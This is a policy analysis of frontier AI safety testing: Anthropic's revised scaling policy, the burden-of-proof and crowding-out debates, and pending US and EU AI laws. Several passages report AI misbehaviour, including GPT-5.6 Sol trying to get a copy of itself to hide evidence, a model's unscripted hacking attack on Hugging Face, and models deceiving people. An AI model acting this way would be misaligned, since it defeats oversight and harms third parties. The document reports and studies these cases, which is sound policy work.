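Suppose *D*, the company's loss if it fails to declare a dangerous capability that its model has, is 100. If the required response is a filter that costs 5, the company should declare when it thinks the probability that the model has the capability is above 5%. If the response is a halt that costs 60, it should wait until that probability is above 60%, even though the model and the tests are the same. A more expensive response makes each declaration matter more but also makes declarations rarer, and the company that pays for the response also decides whether to declare.

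### The case against

Zvi objects that Anthropic abandoned a commitment not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous. Other critics say that employees had repeatedly described the policy to them as a way for the company to bind itself, and that people chose jobs partly because of it. They say that if Anthropic had meant to stop only when its rivals did, it should have written that down in 2023.

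Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. But he points out that the company could always revise the policy, and says he has seen few specifics about who promised what to whom. He is right that an exit existed from the beginning, since METR's original proposal allowed a company to continue if others were already creating intolerable risks. But the company was meant to do so openly. As Painter described it in 2025, it would notify the authorities, press for state intervention, and make clear to its staff and the public that the danger was no longer hypothetical.

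Under version 3.0, a company in that position explains itself in a Risk Report that covers how its safeguards compare with its rivals' and what it has done to raise awareness. The report could be thorough, but few people outside the field are likely to read it. Karnofsky doubts they would have listened to the alarm either. He fears that using the old exit would have taught other developers that they could scrap a commitment as soon as it became inconvenient and nobody would be concerned.

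Critics see the timing as the most damaging fact. Anthropic kept the promise while doing so required little sacrifice, and dropped it when its own leaders thought it might soon require a halt. Karnofsky does not dispute that sequence. He wanted the change made early because a last-minute change would have looked worse and sent a stronger signal that nobody keeps such promises.

His argument is convincing against a promise to stop alone for years, but weaker as a case against all unconditional promises to wait. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August 2026, held back its largest planned run for longer, and still launched its flagship model on 3 September, so a leading company can evidently survive a short delay. Anthropic could have promised, for instance, to wait up to two months for an outside review after a model crossed a threshold, whatever its rivals were doing. That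 would not have solved the problem of unattainable safeguards, but a test result would still have automatically caused a delay.

The critics also have a good reply to the argument about distorted judgement. If expensive consequences tempt a company to misread its own tests, somebody else could read them. Anthropic itself says it would probably be best for third parties to decide which safety arguments are adequate. Removing the consequences makes it easier for the company to be honest about a threshold, but also makes the threshold less important.

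So far there is little sign that the rewrite has made it easier for Anthropic to declare that a threshold has been crossed. When METR published findings on its pace in November, Anthropic promised a report but did not declare that it had crossed its threshold for automated research. It may simply be taking care, and a declaration would still have consequences, since version 3.0 ties mandatory outside review and the promises about competitors to the same level of ability. A prompt declaration would have been good evidence for Karnofsky's theory.

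### How much a result has overcome

Test results do lead to added safeguards. The ASL-3 case involved no known incident or government order, and an insider explains in detail how the policy changed what people did. A result can also restrain a company long after launch, in ways that may never show up in a list of decisions. Karnofsky recalls colleagues objecting to changes in the filters because they would have to explain the changes in the next public report on safeguards.

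There is fairly good evidence that test results can lead developers to restrict access to a model. Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview before the US government had shown that it could shut a model down, and OpenAI withheld Astra's most dangerous abilities from the public. Both companies kept some customers and could widen access later, which makes restriction much easier to accept than a halt.

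Delays have happened too, but the longest training pauses followed incidents rather than test results. A test result may have held back some of OpenAI's internal work on Astra in August, but the company was also dealing with the aftermath of the Hugging Face incident at the time. GPT-6.1 Astra is a better example. It counts as a delay if OpenAI eventually releases a repaired version, and as a cancellation otherwise. No other case in the table is close to a cancellation.

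None of the cases clearly shows a test result overcoming a strong commercial interest without outside pressure. Anthropic adopted the ASL-3 safeguards without such pressure, but they were affordable. GPT-6.1 Astra was a valuable product, but OpenAI shelved it during a crisis. Mythos Preview comes closest, but Anthropic may have had other reasons to limit access. The record could omit cases in which a company quietly dropped a dangerous model, because the company would have little reason to announce it. It would also omit cases in which staff saw an alarming result and the company launched anyway.

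The critic who earlier put the chance that anyone would be obliged to act at 0.2 should therefore give different estimates for different actions. Her figure looks too low for adding a filter that costs a few per cent of revenue, but nothing so far gives her much reason to raise it for giving up a profitable model while competitors keep selling theirs.

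## Whether testing prepares the way for stronger rules or displaces them

In October 2023, when Anthropic was the only company with a responsible scaling policy, people who feared an AI catastrophe were already arguing about what such policies would lead to. Supporters expected governments to turn the voluntary promises into law, while opponents expected governments to assume from the promises that somebody was dealing with the problem and leave it alone. Enough time has passed to check some of these predictions.

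### The case for scaling policies in 2023

Hubinger (2023), who worked at Anthropic and had helped draft its scaling policy, made the most ambitious case in *RSPs are pauses done right*. He complained that campaigners for a pause had no specific demand. Unless they wanted development to stop permanently, he argued, they must have had some condition in mind for restarting it, and they could ask companies and governments to write that condition into a scaling policy. Those who did want a permanent stop could ask for thresholds that nobody could meet.

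Hubinger also thought it would be easier to get companies and governments to agree to scaling policies. The strictest conditions would apply only to future models, and both give up future value more readily than present value. People who doubted that language models would ever become dangerous could agree to the limits too, because they would expect the limits never to apply. He expected early successes to build influence, much as US presidents who win votes in Congress find later votes easier to win.

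| Hubinger's path to safety | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Companies promise to stop scaling at set levels of capability | Twelve companies had policies by December 2025, but Anthropic has withdrawn its promise to stop |
| Governments turn the promises into hard regulation | The EU, California and New York have written parts of the procedure into law |
| Researchers learn to check a model's aims by understanding how it works inside | They can detect some hidden recognition of tests, but cannot rule out hidden aims |
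| Governments demand that kind of proof for models that could seize control | No government does |

He offered this as one way things could go well, not as a forecast, so the unfinished steps don't prove him wrong. The order of events is a bigger problem for his argument. Anthropic's promise was easy to make because the burden would come later, but Anthropic withdrew it before any law had replaced it.

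Holden Karnofsky made a more cautious case in *We're not ready*. He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. He also wrote that if everyone shared his views, the world would immediately pause development of larger models, better chips and better algorithms, possibly for decades.

He feared getting only part of this, so he did not campaign for it. If a ban stopped large training runs but let chips and algorithms keep improving, it could end in a sudden surge of progress. He guessed that a US law against training runs beyond the current frontier would probably be good if it had broad public support. He thought an executive order that the next president was likely to cancel would be bad.

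Karnofsky called scaling policies a "robustly good compromise". People could accept that certain test results would justify a pause whether they thought the danger was remote, thought safety research would keep up, or cared mainly about staying ahead of other countries. Later negotiations could add further conditions. He also said that regulation would be necessary and should almost certainly be stricter than anything companies imposed on themselves.

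### What the critics replied

Some of the replies were about the name. In the 2023 dialogue *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?*, a sceptic objected that the phrase implies that a company can scale responsibly and should normally continue. The sceptic preferred "Conditional Pause Commitments", and the other participant agreed that this was better. Joe Collman, replying to Hubinger, compared the phrase to "responsible fishing policy", which doesn't suggest a plan to stop fishing. Neither side offered evidence that the name influenced lawmakers. METR has since adopted the more neutral "frontier safety policies", though Anthropic has kept the original.

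A more serious worry was that policymakers would mistake the policies for sufficient progress. One critic of Hubinger's post wanted companies to tell governments plainly that their safety ideas were primitive and that voluntary commitments were not enough. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had instead said on a podcast that month that the "extreme position" of pausing "doesn't make much sense to me either". Hubinger agreed that the policies might fail in practice and said he was writing partly to increase public pressure on them.

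Karnofsky thought the risk was fairly low whether or not tough rules had strong political support. If they did, politicians would treat the companies' policies as a minimum. If they didn't, a conditional promise to pause would be much better than nothing.

That reasoning assumes that the policies do not change how much support there is. Hubinger's critic denied this, writing that "the odds of meaningful policy getting implemented are not independent of our actions". When respected insiders call a moratorium unrealistic, it becomes less realistic. The critic also thought that people underestimated how far acceptable opinion could move, and later events supported this view. By September 2026 Amodei was calling on the whole industry to slow down. But he did so after a summer of incidents, so his change of position is weak evidence about whether scaling policies had helped or hindered.

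Critics also accused the supporters of defending ideal policies instead of real ones. METR, then called ARC Evals, had described what a good policy would contain. Anthropic's policy was the only real example, and the sceptic in the dialogue thought people kept confusing it with the ideal. Hubinger's critic said a good policy would name its tests, the results that trigger a response, the safeguards that follow, and the evidence that they would work. Anthropic's policy was vague about much of this, and it put off writing the tests and safeguards for its most dangerous models.

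A defender answered that Anthropic had not been reckless, because nobody knew how to write the better version. The critic accepted this but thought it was a reason to tell governments that no adequate policy was possible yet, rather than promote the idea to them.

The participants in the dialogue roughly forecast a 60% chance that Anthropic would specify tests and some safeguards for its next level within two years, provided that it had not already reached the level below, ASL-3. The sceptic worried more about the other 40%, in which the policy relieves pressure on Anthropic and then "never really materializes". Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 safeguards before the two years were up, so the forecast no longer applied. Two months earlier, though, it had dropped its promise to define the next level's tests first, which is close to what the sceptic feared. However, if Karnofsky's later account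 is right, the policy had by then led Anthropic to build better filters against misuse than it otherwise would have.

### Who should have to prove what

A conditional pause and an immediate pause can have the same condition for continuing. They differ in what happens while nobody can tell whether the condition holds. This is the subject of the burden-of-proof argument, which the ControlAI adviser makes in *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*:

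1. Leading experts have warned that AI could cause human extinction, but they disagree about how likely this is, when it might happen and how to prevent it.
2. If experts reasonably disagree about whether a research programme could kill everyone, the people running it should have to show that it won't.
3. Testing lets them continue until somebody else shows that a particular model is dangerous.
4. Testing therefore puts the burden of proof on the wrong side.

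Few people dispute that the experts disagree, but the size of the possible loss has to justify caution, because experts also disagree about many harmless things. If a project would bring 1 unit of benefit and a catastrophe would do 1,000 units of harm, the project is worthwhile only when the chance of catastrophe is below about one in 1,000. Experts who put the risk at 1% and 50% should therefore both reject the project. Disagreement would affect the decision if some experts put the risk at 1% and others at one in 10,000.

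The adviser wants proof "beyond a shadow of doubt", which is much stricter than a risk limit of one in 1,000. No developer could provide such proof, because tests cannot establish an upper limit on what a model can do. His standard therefore amounts to a ban, which he openly supports. Someone who would accept a small risk can agree that developers should bear the burden of proof without supporting a ban.

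Whether testing favours developers depends on what the law or policy requires when the evidence is inconclusive. The regulator in the earlier example thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous and has a test that flags 80% of dangerous models and 5% of harmless ones. One possible rule stops the developer only if danger is more likely than not, while a stricter rule lets the developer proceed only if the chance of danger is below 1%.

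| Evidence | Chance of danger | Stop only if danger is likely | Proceed only below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 20% | Proceed | Stop |
| One pass | 5% | Proceed | Stop |
| Two independent passes | 1.1% | Proceed | Stop |
| Three independent passes | 0.2% | Proceed | Proceed |
| One alarm | 80% | Stop | Stop |

The lenient rule lets a developer proceed if it runs no tests, which gives it a reason not to test. Under the strict rule, it has to find good tests and pass them. This is a strong argument for putting the burden of proof on developers, but not against testing, because the strict rule requires more tests.

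Current practice is closer to the lenient rule. *Shifting the burden of proof* criticizes some evaluators for treating a model as safe by default if they find no evidence of danger. Anthropic's precautionary biology safeguards of May 2025 were closer to the strict rule. In 2023, one defender of scaling policies said good ones would require a safety argument before every risky step, but admitted it was unclear how good those arguments would be if the policies were voluntary.

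A reader of the adviser's essay replied that in common-law countries the burden already lies with people who want regulation, because an activity is legal until legislators restrict it. This is true of the burden of persuading legislators to pass a law, but that law can still require developers to prove that their models are safe.

The same reader pointed to American drug regulation, which shows how one burden can lead to the other. At first anyone could sell almost any medicine. Regulators gained powers in stages during the first half of the twentieth century, and from 1962 manufacturers had to prove that a drug was safe and effective. The reader thought this final step had needed both the earlier laws and a public outcry over one disaster.

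Defenders can cite this history as evidence that demanding proof is easier once an agency and its methods exist. Critics can point out that the requirement for proof took decades and a disaster. A country can recover from a bad drug, but nobody would survive the accident the adviser fears, and it could happen while a regulator is still gaining its powers in stages.

### Whether testing crowds out regulation

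The adviser's other main claim is that evaluations "crowd out effort" at passing the regulations they depend on. This could happen because engineers who might have advised legislators build tests instead, because donors fund evaluators instead of campaigns, or because politicians see a busy testing industry and feel less need to act. He adds that evaluators rarely mention extinction, and that in his experience people take their silence to mean the situation isn't urgent. Another reader thought even an accurate finding that a model can't yet cause a catastrophe might make people complacent.

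*AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* (Abdu and Jacobs, 2026) gives an academic version of the worry about reassurance. Experts and affected groups usually negotiate a technical standard, such as one for medical devices, before testers check products against it. With AI, the paper argues, the tests came first, and people now treat them as standards although nobody has agreed on what a model should have to achieve. Companies can choose the tests that suit them and gain a reputation for safety expertise by writing them.

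To show how testing can delay regulation, Abdu and Jacobs quote Amodei's testimony to a US Senate subcommittee. He said that the science of testing AI was in its infancy compared with the testing of aircraft and cars, and he asked for money to improve it. They interpret this as a case for postponing regulation. But Amodei said the money was needed to make "a testing and auditing regime" effective, which sounds just as much like preparation for regulation. Abdu and Jacobs show how companies could use testing to delay lawmakers, but not how often this has happened. They would keep evaluations, but they want standards to come first and the public to have a say in both.

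Defenders reply that regulation and testing each depend on the other. They argue that lawmakers hesitate to require something nobody knows how to do, but if evaluators already have working methods, a legislature only has to require cooperation with them. One reader said evaluators were often "quite instrumental" in getting AI laws passed, and listed the EU's AI Act, New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53 among existing laws. He qualified this with "as far as I'm aware" and gave no details.

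These laws disprove the strongest version of the displacement claim, because legislatures did regulate while testing was growing. But they don't show whether testing helped, since without it the laws might never have passed, or might have been stricter.

Almost all the other evidence is anecdotal. *What's the deal with evals* remarks that funders "seem particularly enchanted with evals". METR's $71 million in commitments shows that donors value testing, but not what they would have funded instead. Some might have paid for campaigns, and others for laboratory research. Leicht observes that the same donors often fund both evaluators and advocates. This is weak evidence against displacement, since those donors evidently did not think they had to choose.

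Better evidence would not be hard to collect. Researchers could compare donors' grants to advocacy groups before and after they began funding evaluators, or ask evaluators' staff which other jobs they had seriously considered. They could search committee records for legislators who cited tests as a reason to act or to wait. They could also run an experiment in which some legislative aides read that a model had passed its safety tests and others read nothing about tests, then ask both groups whether they would support requiring a licence for large training runs.

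The size of any effect matters as well as its direction. In the earlier example, a government had a 30% chance of adopting a stricter rule if nobody tested, and testing did more harm than good only if it cut that chance below about 17%. On those numbers, a critic would have to show that testing nearly halves the chance of a stricter rule. Diverting a few engineers probably would not reduce it that much, but widespread complacency among legislators might.

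### When politicians ask for more evidence

Lawmakers may also use the lack of alarming results as a reason to wait. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's AI safety bill SB 1047, he called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". Members of Congress who opposed the bill had told him there was little scientific evidence that advanced models could cause mass casualties.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, object that the available evidence is a biased sample. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on what went wrong after its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Researchers study harms that are easy to measure, and an unprecedented disaster has no earlier cases to study. The space shuttle Challenger, for example, had flown successfully nine times before it exploded.

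Much of the research also comes from the companies that regulation would affect. Casper and colleagues found that one prominent call for evidence-based AI policy had seventeen authors, five of whom had not disclosed their ties to for-profit companies. One of the five was Meta's vice president of AI research.

They compare today's demands for evidence with earlier ones that delayed regulation of tobacco and fossil fuels. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence". The resemblance is uncomfortable, but it doesn't show that today's sceptics are wrong, because an honest person would also ask for evidence if the danger were imaginary. The cases also differ because there was already strong evidence by 1965 that smoking caused cancer, while the evidence about AI catastrophe is mostly indirect.

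It is fairer to judge people who ask for more evidence by whether they support rules that would produce it. Casper and colleagues want governments to begin with such rules, and they list fifteen goals for identifying and studying AI risks. The call for evidence-based policy that they criticise sets a high standard of proof only for "highly committal" measures, so it is consistent with supporting compulsory reporting now.

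Compulsory testing and disclosure would fit this programme well. Voluntary testing fits less well because the company still chooses what to publish. A rule that lets any model proceed until a test finds danger would repeat the mistake Casper and colleagues warn about, since the law would require evidence of danger before anyone acted but would not require anyone to look for it.

### Leicht's four political risks

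Leicht sees four ways opponents could discredit testing before it could help bring in regulation.

Evaluators' ties to advocates are easy to attack. Dan Hendrycks helped draft SB 1047 while involved with Gray Swan, a for-profit company that sells evaluations. Leicht thinks this conflict of interest may have reduced support for the bill before Hendrycks resolved it. He would prefer evaluators to be ordinary businesses with no political mission, working for governments and civil society groups. This would answer the charge that evaluators lobby for their own funding, but businesses also have to please their customers, so it would work best if the customers were not the developers.

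The second risk is that evaluators have reasons to favour dramatic results. A model that deceives people in 1% of trials makes almost as good a headline as one that does so in 50%, so press coverage gives evaluators little reason to measure the rate carefully. Developers, who can also benefit from such headlines, decide which evaluators get access to their models and which findings appear in their reports. Alarming results will lose their value as a basis for policy if the public comes to see them as advertising.

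The third risk is that each side sees what it expects in the same result. Leicht points out that this makes it hard to agree on a legal threshold for scheming, because one side will say the model has crossed it and the other will dismiss the test as a toy example. He recommends giving more prominence to how often models misbehave without special encouragement, and to how much additional harm their help would cause. The Hugging Face attack began in a hacking test, but it was harder to dismiss as a toy example because nobody had scripted it.

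The last risk is that everyone gets used to inaction. Leicht doesn't think current results show serious danger, and he argues that if they did, evaluators should be publicly demanding a halt. If the results are only early signs of where the technology is heading, presenting them as alarming will make later warnings easier to ignore. He imagines a sceptic saying that evaluators worried about OpenAI's o1, the company released it anyway, and nothing happened. He concludes that wider use of evaluations under present conditions "might make things worse".

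He proposes that evaluators, or someone who combines their findings, state whether a result concerns the model itself or the direction of progress, and recommend whether to release the model. People could then check whether anyone had raised a false alarm. But a harmless release wouldn't prove that a warning was mistaken. If a company released five models against advice and each had an independent 10% chance of causing a disaster, there would be a 59% chance that none of them did.

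## Which alternatives are politically possible

Which policy a critic of testing should support depends partly on which policies can pass. Suppose two campaigners accept the figures from the earlier example, in which testing averts a given harm 12% of the time and a strict licensing rule would avert it 80% of the time. The first thinks the rule has a 30% chance of becoming law, so campaigning for it would avert the harm 24% of the time (0.3 × 0.8), and she should leave testing to others. The second thinks the chance is 5%, which lowers that figure to 4%, so he should help build better tests. The two options are equal at a 15% chance, and either campaigner would switch if their estimate crossed that point. This assumes each person's effort decides the outcome, but the ranking would be the same if both efforts mattered a hundred times less.

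More evidence that tests are weak would not settle the disagreement over which alternatives are politically possible, but an election result might. Estimates of a law's chances should also account for timing. If a law has a 60% chance of passing and, if it passes, a 50% chance of doing so before the damage is done, it should be counted as having a 30% chance.

### Congress after the midterms

Most of the American alternatives to testing are still proposals. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. As of October, Congress had not passed a federal AI law, according to CNA. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed by then lapses.

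| Measure | What sets it off | Standing at the start of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A system's abilities | Introduced in both chambers in September |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | For suspension, a finding of imminent catastrophic risk; for audits, a company's size | Introduced in July; one of its authors is rewriting it |
| Anthropic's draft bill | A judge's order | Shown privately to lawmakers |
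| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | A serious incident | In a House committee |
| AI Agent Accountability Act; CLAIM Act | Hacking by an AI agent | Proposed |
| AI Data Center Moratorium Act (S. 4214) | Building a data centre | In a Senate committee since March |
| Limits on selling chips to China | A sale or rental | House leaders of both parties want them in the annual defence bill |
| White House Accord | Nothing; it is voluntary | Signed in September |
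| Frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois | Developing a frontier model | Enacted |
| EU AI Act | Offering a model in Europe | In force |

The elections of 3 November changed the American bills' chances of passing. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will hold at least 259 seats to 173 in the next House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. They could pass a bill in the House without Republican votes. In the Senate, most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster, so four Republicans would have to join them. Overriding a veto by President Trump would take two-thirds of each chamber, which means about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

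Voters evidently care about AI, but it is less clear what they want. In one exit poll, 56% called AI and data centers a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Because the question combines AI with data centers, a voter angry about electricity bills would give the same answer as one who fears that AI will cause human extinction. Voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centers, which suggests that many of them were thinking of electricity bills.

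Trump told the United Nations in September that his government would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. He prefers voluntary arrangements such as the White House Accord. Courts cannot enforce the accord's terms on internal controls and outside auditors. A June executive order, described in ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, likewise lets developers choose whether to share models with the government before release. Yet that same month, his Commerce Department forced Anthropic to take its best models offline. Trump's general statements about restraint therefore don't reliably predict how his officials will treat a particular company.

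### A ban on superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced their proposed ban on superintelligence on 3 September and unveiled the bill on 23 September. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit their plans before developing a model and get approval before releasing it, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Individuals who broke the rules could face up to 20 years in prison.

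The ban needs capability tests because it defines its target by what a system can do. Sanders and Casar's one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covers any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that somebody could easily modify to do so. The press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, says "exceeds" and "most domains", so it would exclude an AI that only equalled human experts at everything, which the summary would cover. Under either wording, somebody has to measure the system, and the summary's clause about easy modification again raises the problem of knowing when elicitation is finished.

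A second part of the definition covers systems able to destroy or disempower humanity. Nobody can test for this ability directly, so regulators would have to infer it from less dangerous abilities, as safety policies do now.

The bill also bans "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which Roll Call lists as the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. Read literally, the ban might cover models already on sale. Since May 2025, Anthropic has been unable to rule out that some of its models could significantly help with biological weapons, and GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence. If the sponsors don't want to ban those models, the new department will have to set capability thresholds by deciding how much help or deception is too much.

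The bill would put the burden of proof on developers, who would have to wait for approval. The pause could begin without any test, but ending it would require rules and a way to review models.

Some employees of leading AI companies signed a statement supporting the bill, including Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, who thinks the most likely outcome of the current path is "an existential catastrophe for humanity". The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) nevertheless described the bill as unlikely to pass the Republican Congress. A Democratic majority would help, but the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group that might have been expected to support the bill, praised the sponsors and asked for "a more measured approach". If such a group won't endorse the ban, eleven Republican senators are unlikely to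 vote to override a veto.

### Orders to suspend a model

Sources give different dates for the FRONTIER Act's introduction. Crowell & Moring date it to June 2026, but LegiScan's record, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), gives 23 July, and the bill's printed text is dated 22 July. The confusion probably comes from an earlier draft by two of the same lawmakers, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, which Roll Call covered on 4 June in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Baeza Garcia (2026) explained in July, in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, that the FRONTIER Act is a separate bill drawn from that draft.

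The *FRONTIER Act*, a 2026 bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon, committing certain crimes unsupervised, or evading control. Because the power covers internal use, it could have applied to the unreleased research model behind the Hugging Face attack, if the model was large enough and the risk serious enough.

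The Secretary can act in two stages. A provisional order needs only a preliminary judgement, not a technical assessment, and lasts up to 45 days. A final order needs written findings and lasts 90 days, after which the Secretary can renew it on fresh findings. A developer has ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary has thirty to decide. Until the order becomes final, courts can review it only on constitutional grounds. A model could therefore be offline for more than six weeks before any other legal challenge began, whereas Commerce's suspension of Fable 5 lasted 18 days.

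Formally, the government could suspend a model without testing it, but in practice it would need evidence quickly. At the hearing, the Secretary has to show that adequate evidence supports the order, and a judge can later strike down a final order as arbitrary. Some of the evidence could come from an incident, as it would have in July. If the government wants to act before anyone gets hurt, most of the evidence will have to come from tests.

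Anthropic's draft, which it showed to lawmakers in October, has a similar definition of danger but reverses the sequence, so the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington before anything stopped. CNA reported that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Requiring a judge's approval would protect companies from an order like the one in June. But the department would need a convincing case at the start, and evaluators often have only suggestive evidence.

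Both proposals also require the risk to be imminent. If a company's models were doubling the speed of its research, that might be an extremely important warning, but it would be hard to tie to a single incident with 50 casualties. According to Lau and colleagues, Trahan's rewrite partly addresses this problem by adding disclosure and audits for AI systems that help build their successors.

The AI Kill Switch Act depends much less on tests. It would cover systems that cost over $100 million in computing to train and earned at least $500 million in the previous year. Companies would have to keep the ability to shut these systems down, and would have to report serious incidents within 15 days. The Department of Homeland Security could then order a slowdown or shutdown. Ted Lieu, who co-wrote the bill, joins the House Democratic leadership in January and wants to pass it before then.

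Rep. Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced their AI kill switch bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, but the bill might not have applied to that attack. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out this gap. The bill covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", whereas the attack began inside a test and mostly involved an unreleased model.

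### Compulsory audits

An audit requirement probably has the broadest support of any domestic rule. OpenAI backed the one in the FRONTIER Act in September, and CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported that this was the first time the company had supported a federal mandate for outside assessment. Anthropic's draft also includes an audit requirement. Senator Maria Cantwell, who is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, wants "continuous" testing by the government and third parties. She has published principles but no bill text, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

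The FRONTIER Act would require two kinds of check. Any developer that has spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years and has revenue above $50 million would need a yearly audit of whether it follows its own safety framework. An auditor can do much of this without new tests, for instance by checking that monitoring covers every training run. The largest developers would also have to hire a licensed verifier and give it access to unredacted records at any time. The verifier would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which requires some measure of what the model can do.

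A verifier could lose its licence if a model it approved proved too dangerous, unless it had identified the problem and the developer ignored its advice. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) adds that a verifier must report an imminent danger to the Secretary within 72 hours. These rules would change the incentives of evaluators, who now risk losing access if they are too harsh and are seldom penalised for leniency. The developer would still choose its verifier, so some pressure to be lenient would remain.

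The main obstacle is disagreement over state laws. As introduced, the bill would stop states from imposing their own transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties on developers, and its sponsors' summary names laws in California, New York and Illinois as examples. On 19 November Trahan proposed letting stricter state laws stay in force, but Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) noted that the full text was not yet available. Obernolte had not agreed to her changes. Without his support, a bill could still pass the House in 2027, but it would be harder to get through the Senate and the White House.

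Obernolte has said he hopes to pass a summer bill before the new Congress begins. Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) describes the bill as creating a federal AI standards centre with $100 million a year. The FRONTIER Act as introduced has no section creating such a centre, so he may have meant another bill.

States can act without waiting for Congress. Democrats now hold 30 governorships and won full control of six more states. But the laws states have passed so far require less than the federal proposals would. California's SB 53, as Governor Newsom signed it in 2025, requires large developers to explain how they use outside assessors but not to hire any. States have also retreated, as Colorado did in May when it replaced its AI law with one that the privacy group EPIC says drops many safety and testing requirements (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy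 Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

In Utah, Republican Doug Fiefia's bill requiring public safety plans cleared a House committee without dissent, but failed in the Senate after the White House called it "unfixable". Fiefia later beat a sitting Republican senator in a primary by 69.5% to 30.5%, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). One primary can't show that voters rewarded him for the bill, but supporting it did not stop him from winning.

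### Liability

Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm its product causes, however careful it was. The court has to establish what happened and whose AI agent did it, but nobody needs to have predicted the agent's abilities. Strict liability is therefore one of the few options that mostly avoid capability tests. A negligence rule would make those tests relevant again, because the court would ask whether a reasonable company would have tested more.

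Two bills would let victims of hacking sue the developers and operators of AI agents: the AI Agent Accountability Act, from Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Chris Murphy, and Trahan's CLAIM Act. Hawley and Murphy's partnership suggests that liability could attract votes from both parties. Liability would suit a case like the Hugging Face one, which involved an identifiable victim and limited damage. But, like California's lawsuit, it could make companies less eager to trace attacks to their own agents.

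Liability works worst for the largest harms. It can't be enforced after a catastrophe that kills everyone, and even in smaller catastrophes a company can't lose more than it is worth. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion runs a 1% risk of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $100 billion, but the company's expected loss is only $10 billion, so it has about a tenth of the incentive it should have. Compulsory insurance would help somewhat, although an insurer would want to know what the model can do before setting a price.

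### Limits on computing power

An inspector can count chips and operations without assessing what the resulting model can do. A cap on computing power is therefore the cleanest alternative to testing, if somebody can choose the right cap. That choice depends on a guess about how much computing a dangerous model needs, and better algorithms keep lowering that amount. If algorithmic improvements tripled how much each operation could achieve every year, a fixed cap would allow 27 times as much effective compute after three years. To hold effective compute steady, a government would have to cut the cap by two-thirds every year.

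The FRONTIER Act covers models based on computing power, with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Officials could raise that threshold but not lower it, so an efficient new model could be more dangerous than today's leading models and still fall outside the law.

Congress does not seem close to capping domestic training runs. The closest proposal is a bill Sanders introduced on 25 March, which would halt construction of new data centers until Congress passes a law protecting the public from AI (U.S. Senate, 2026). The bill would slow growth in computing capacity but would not limit what developers do with the computers they already have. Local restrictions on data centers may push construction elsewhere.

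Limits on China's computing power are much closer to becoming law. Lau and colleagues report that the House leaders of both parties support adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill, which Congress passes almost every year. One candidate, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently ban selling the most advanced chips to China or renting them out remotely. These limits would not make any American company wait, but they could widen the American lead, which would weaken the argument that a careful company can't risk waiting.

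### Europe and China

The EU already has powers that American legislators are still debating. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents about a general-purpose model, evaluate the model and, if necessary, restrict it or withdraw it from the European market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose systemic risk, so regulators can use computing power to decide which models to examine and then use tests to gather evidence about them. These powers don't amount to routine outside evaluation of every model.

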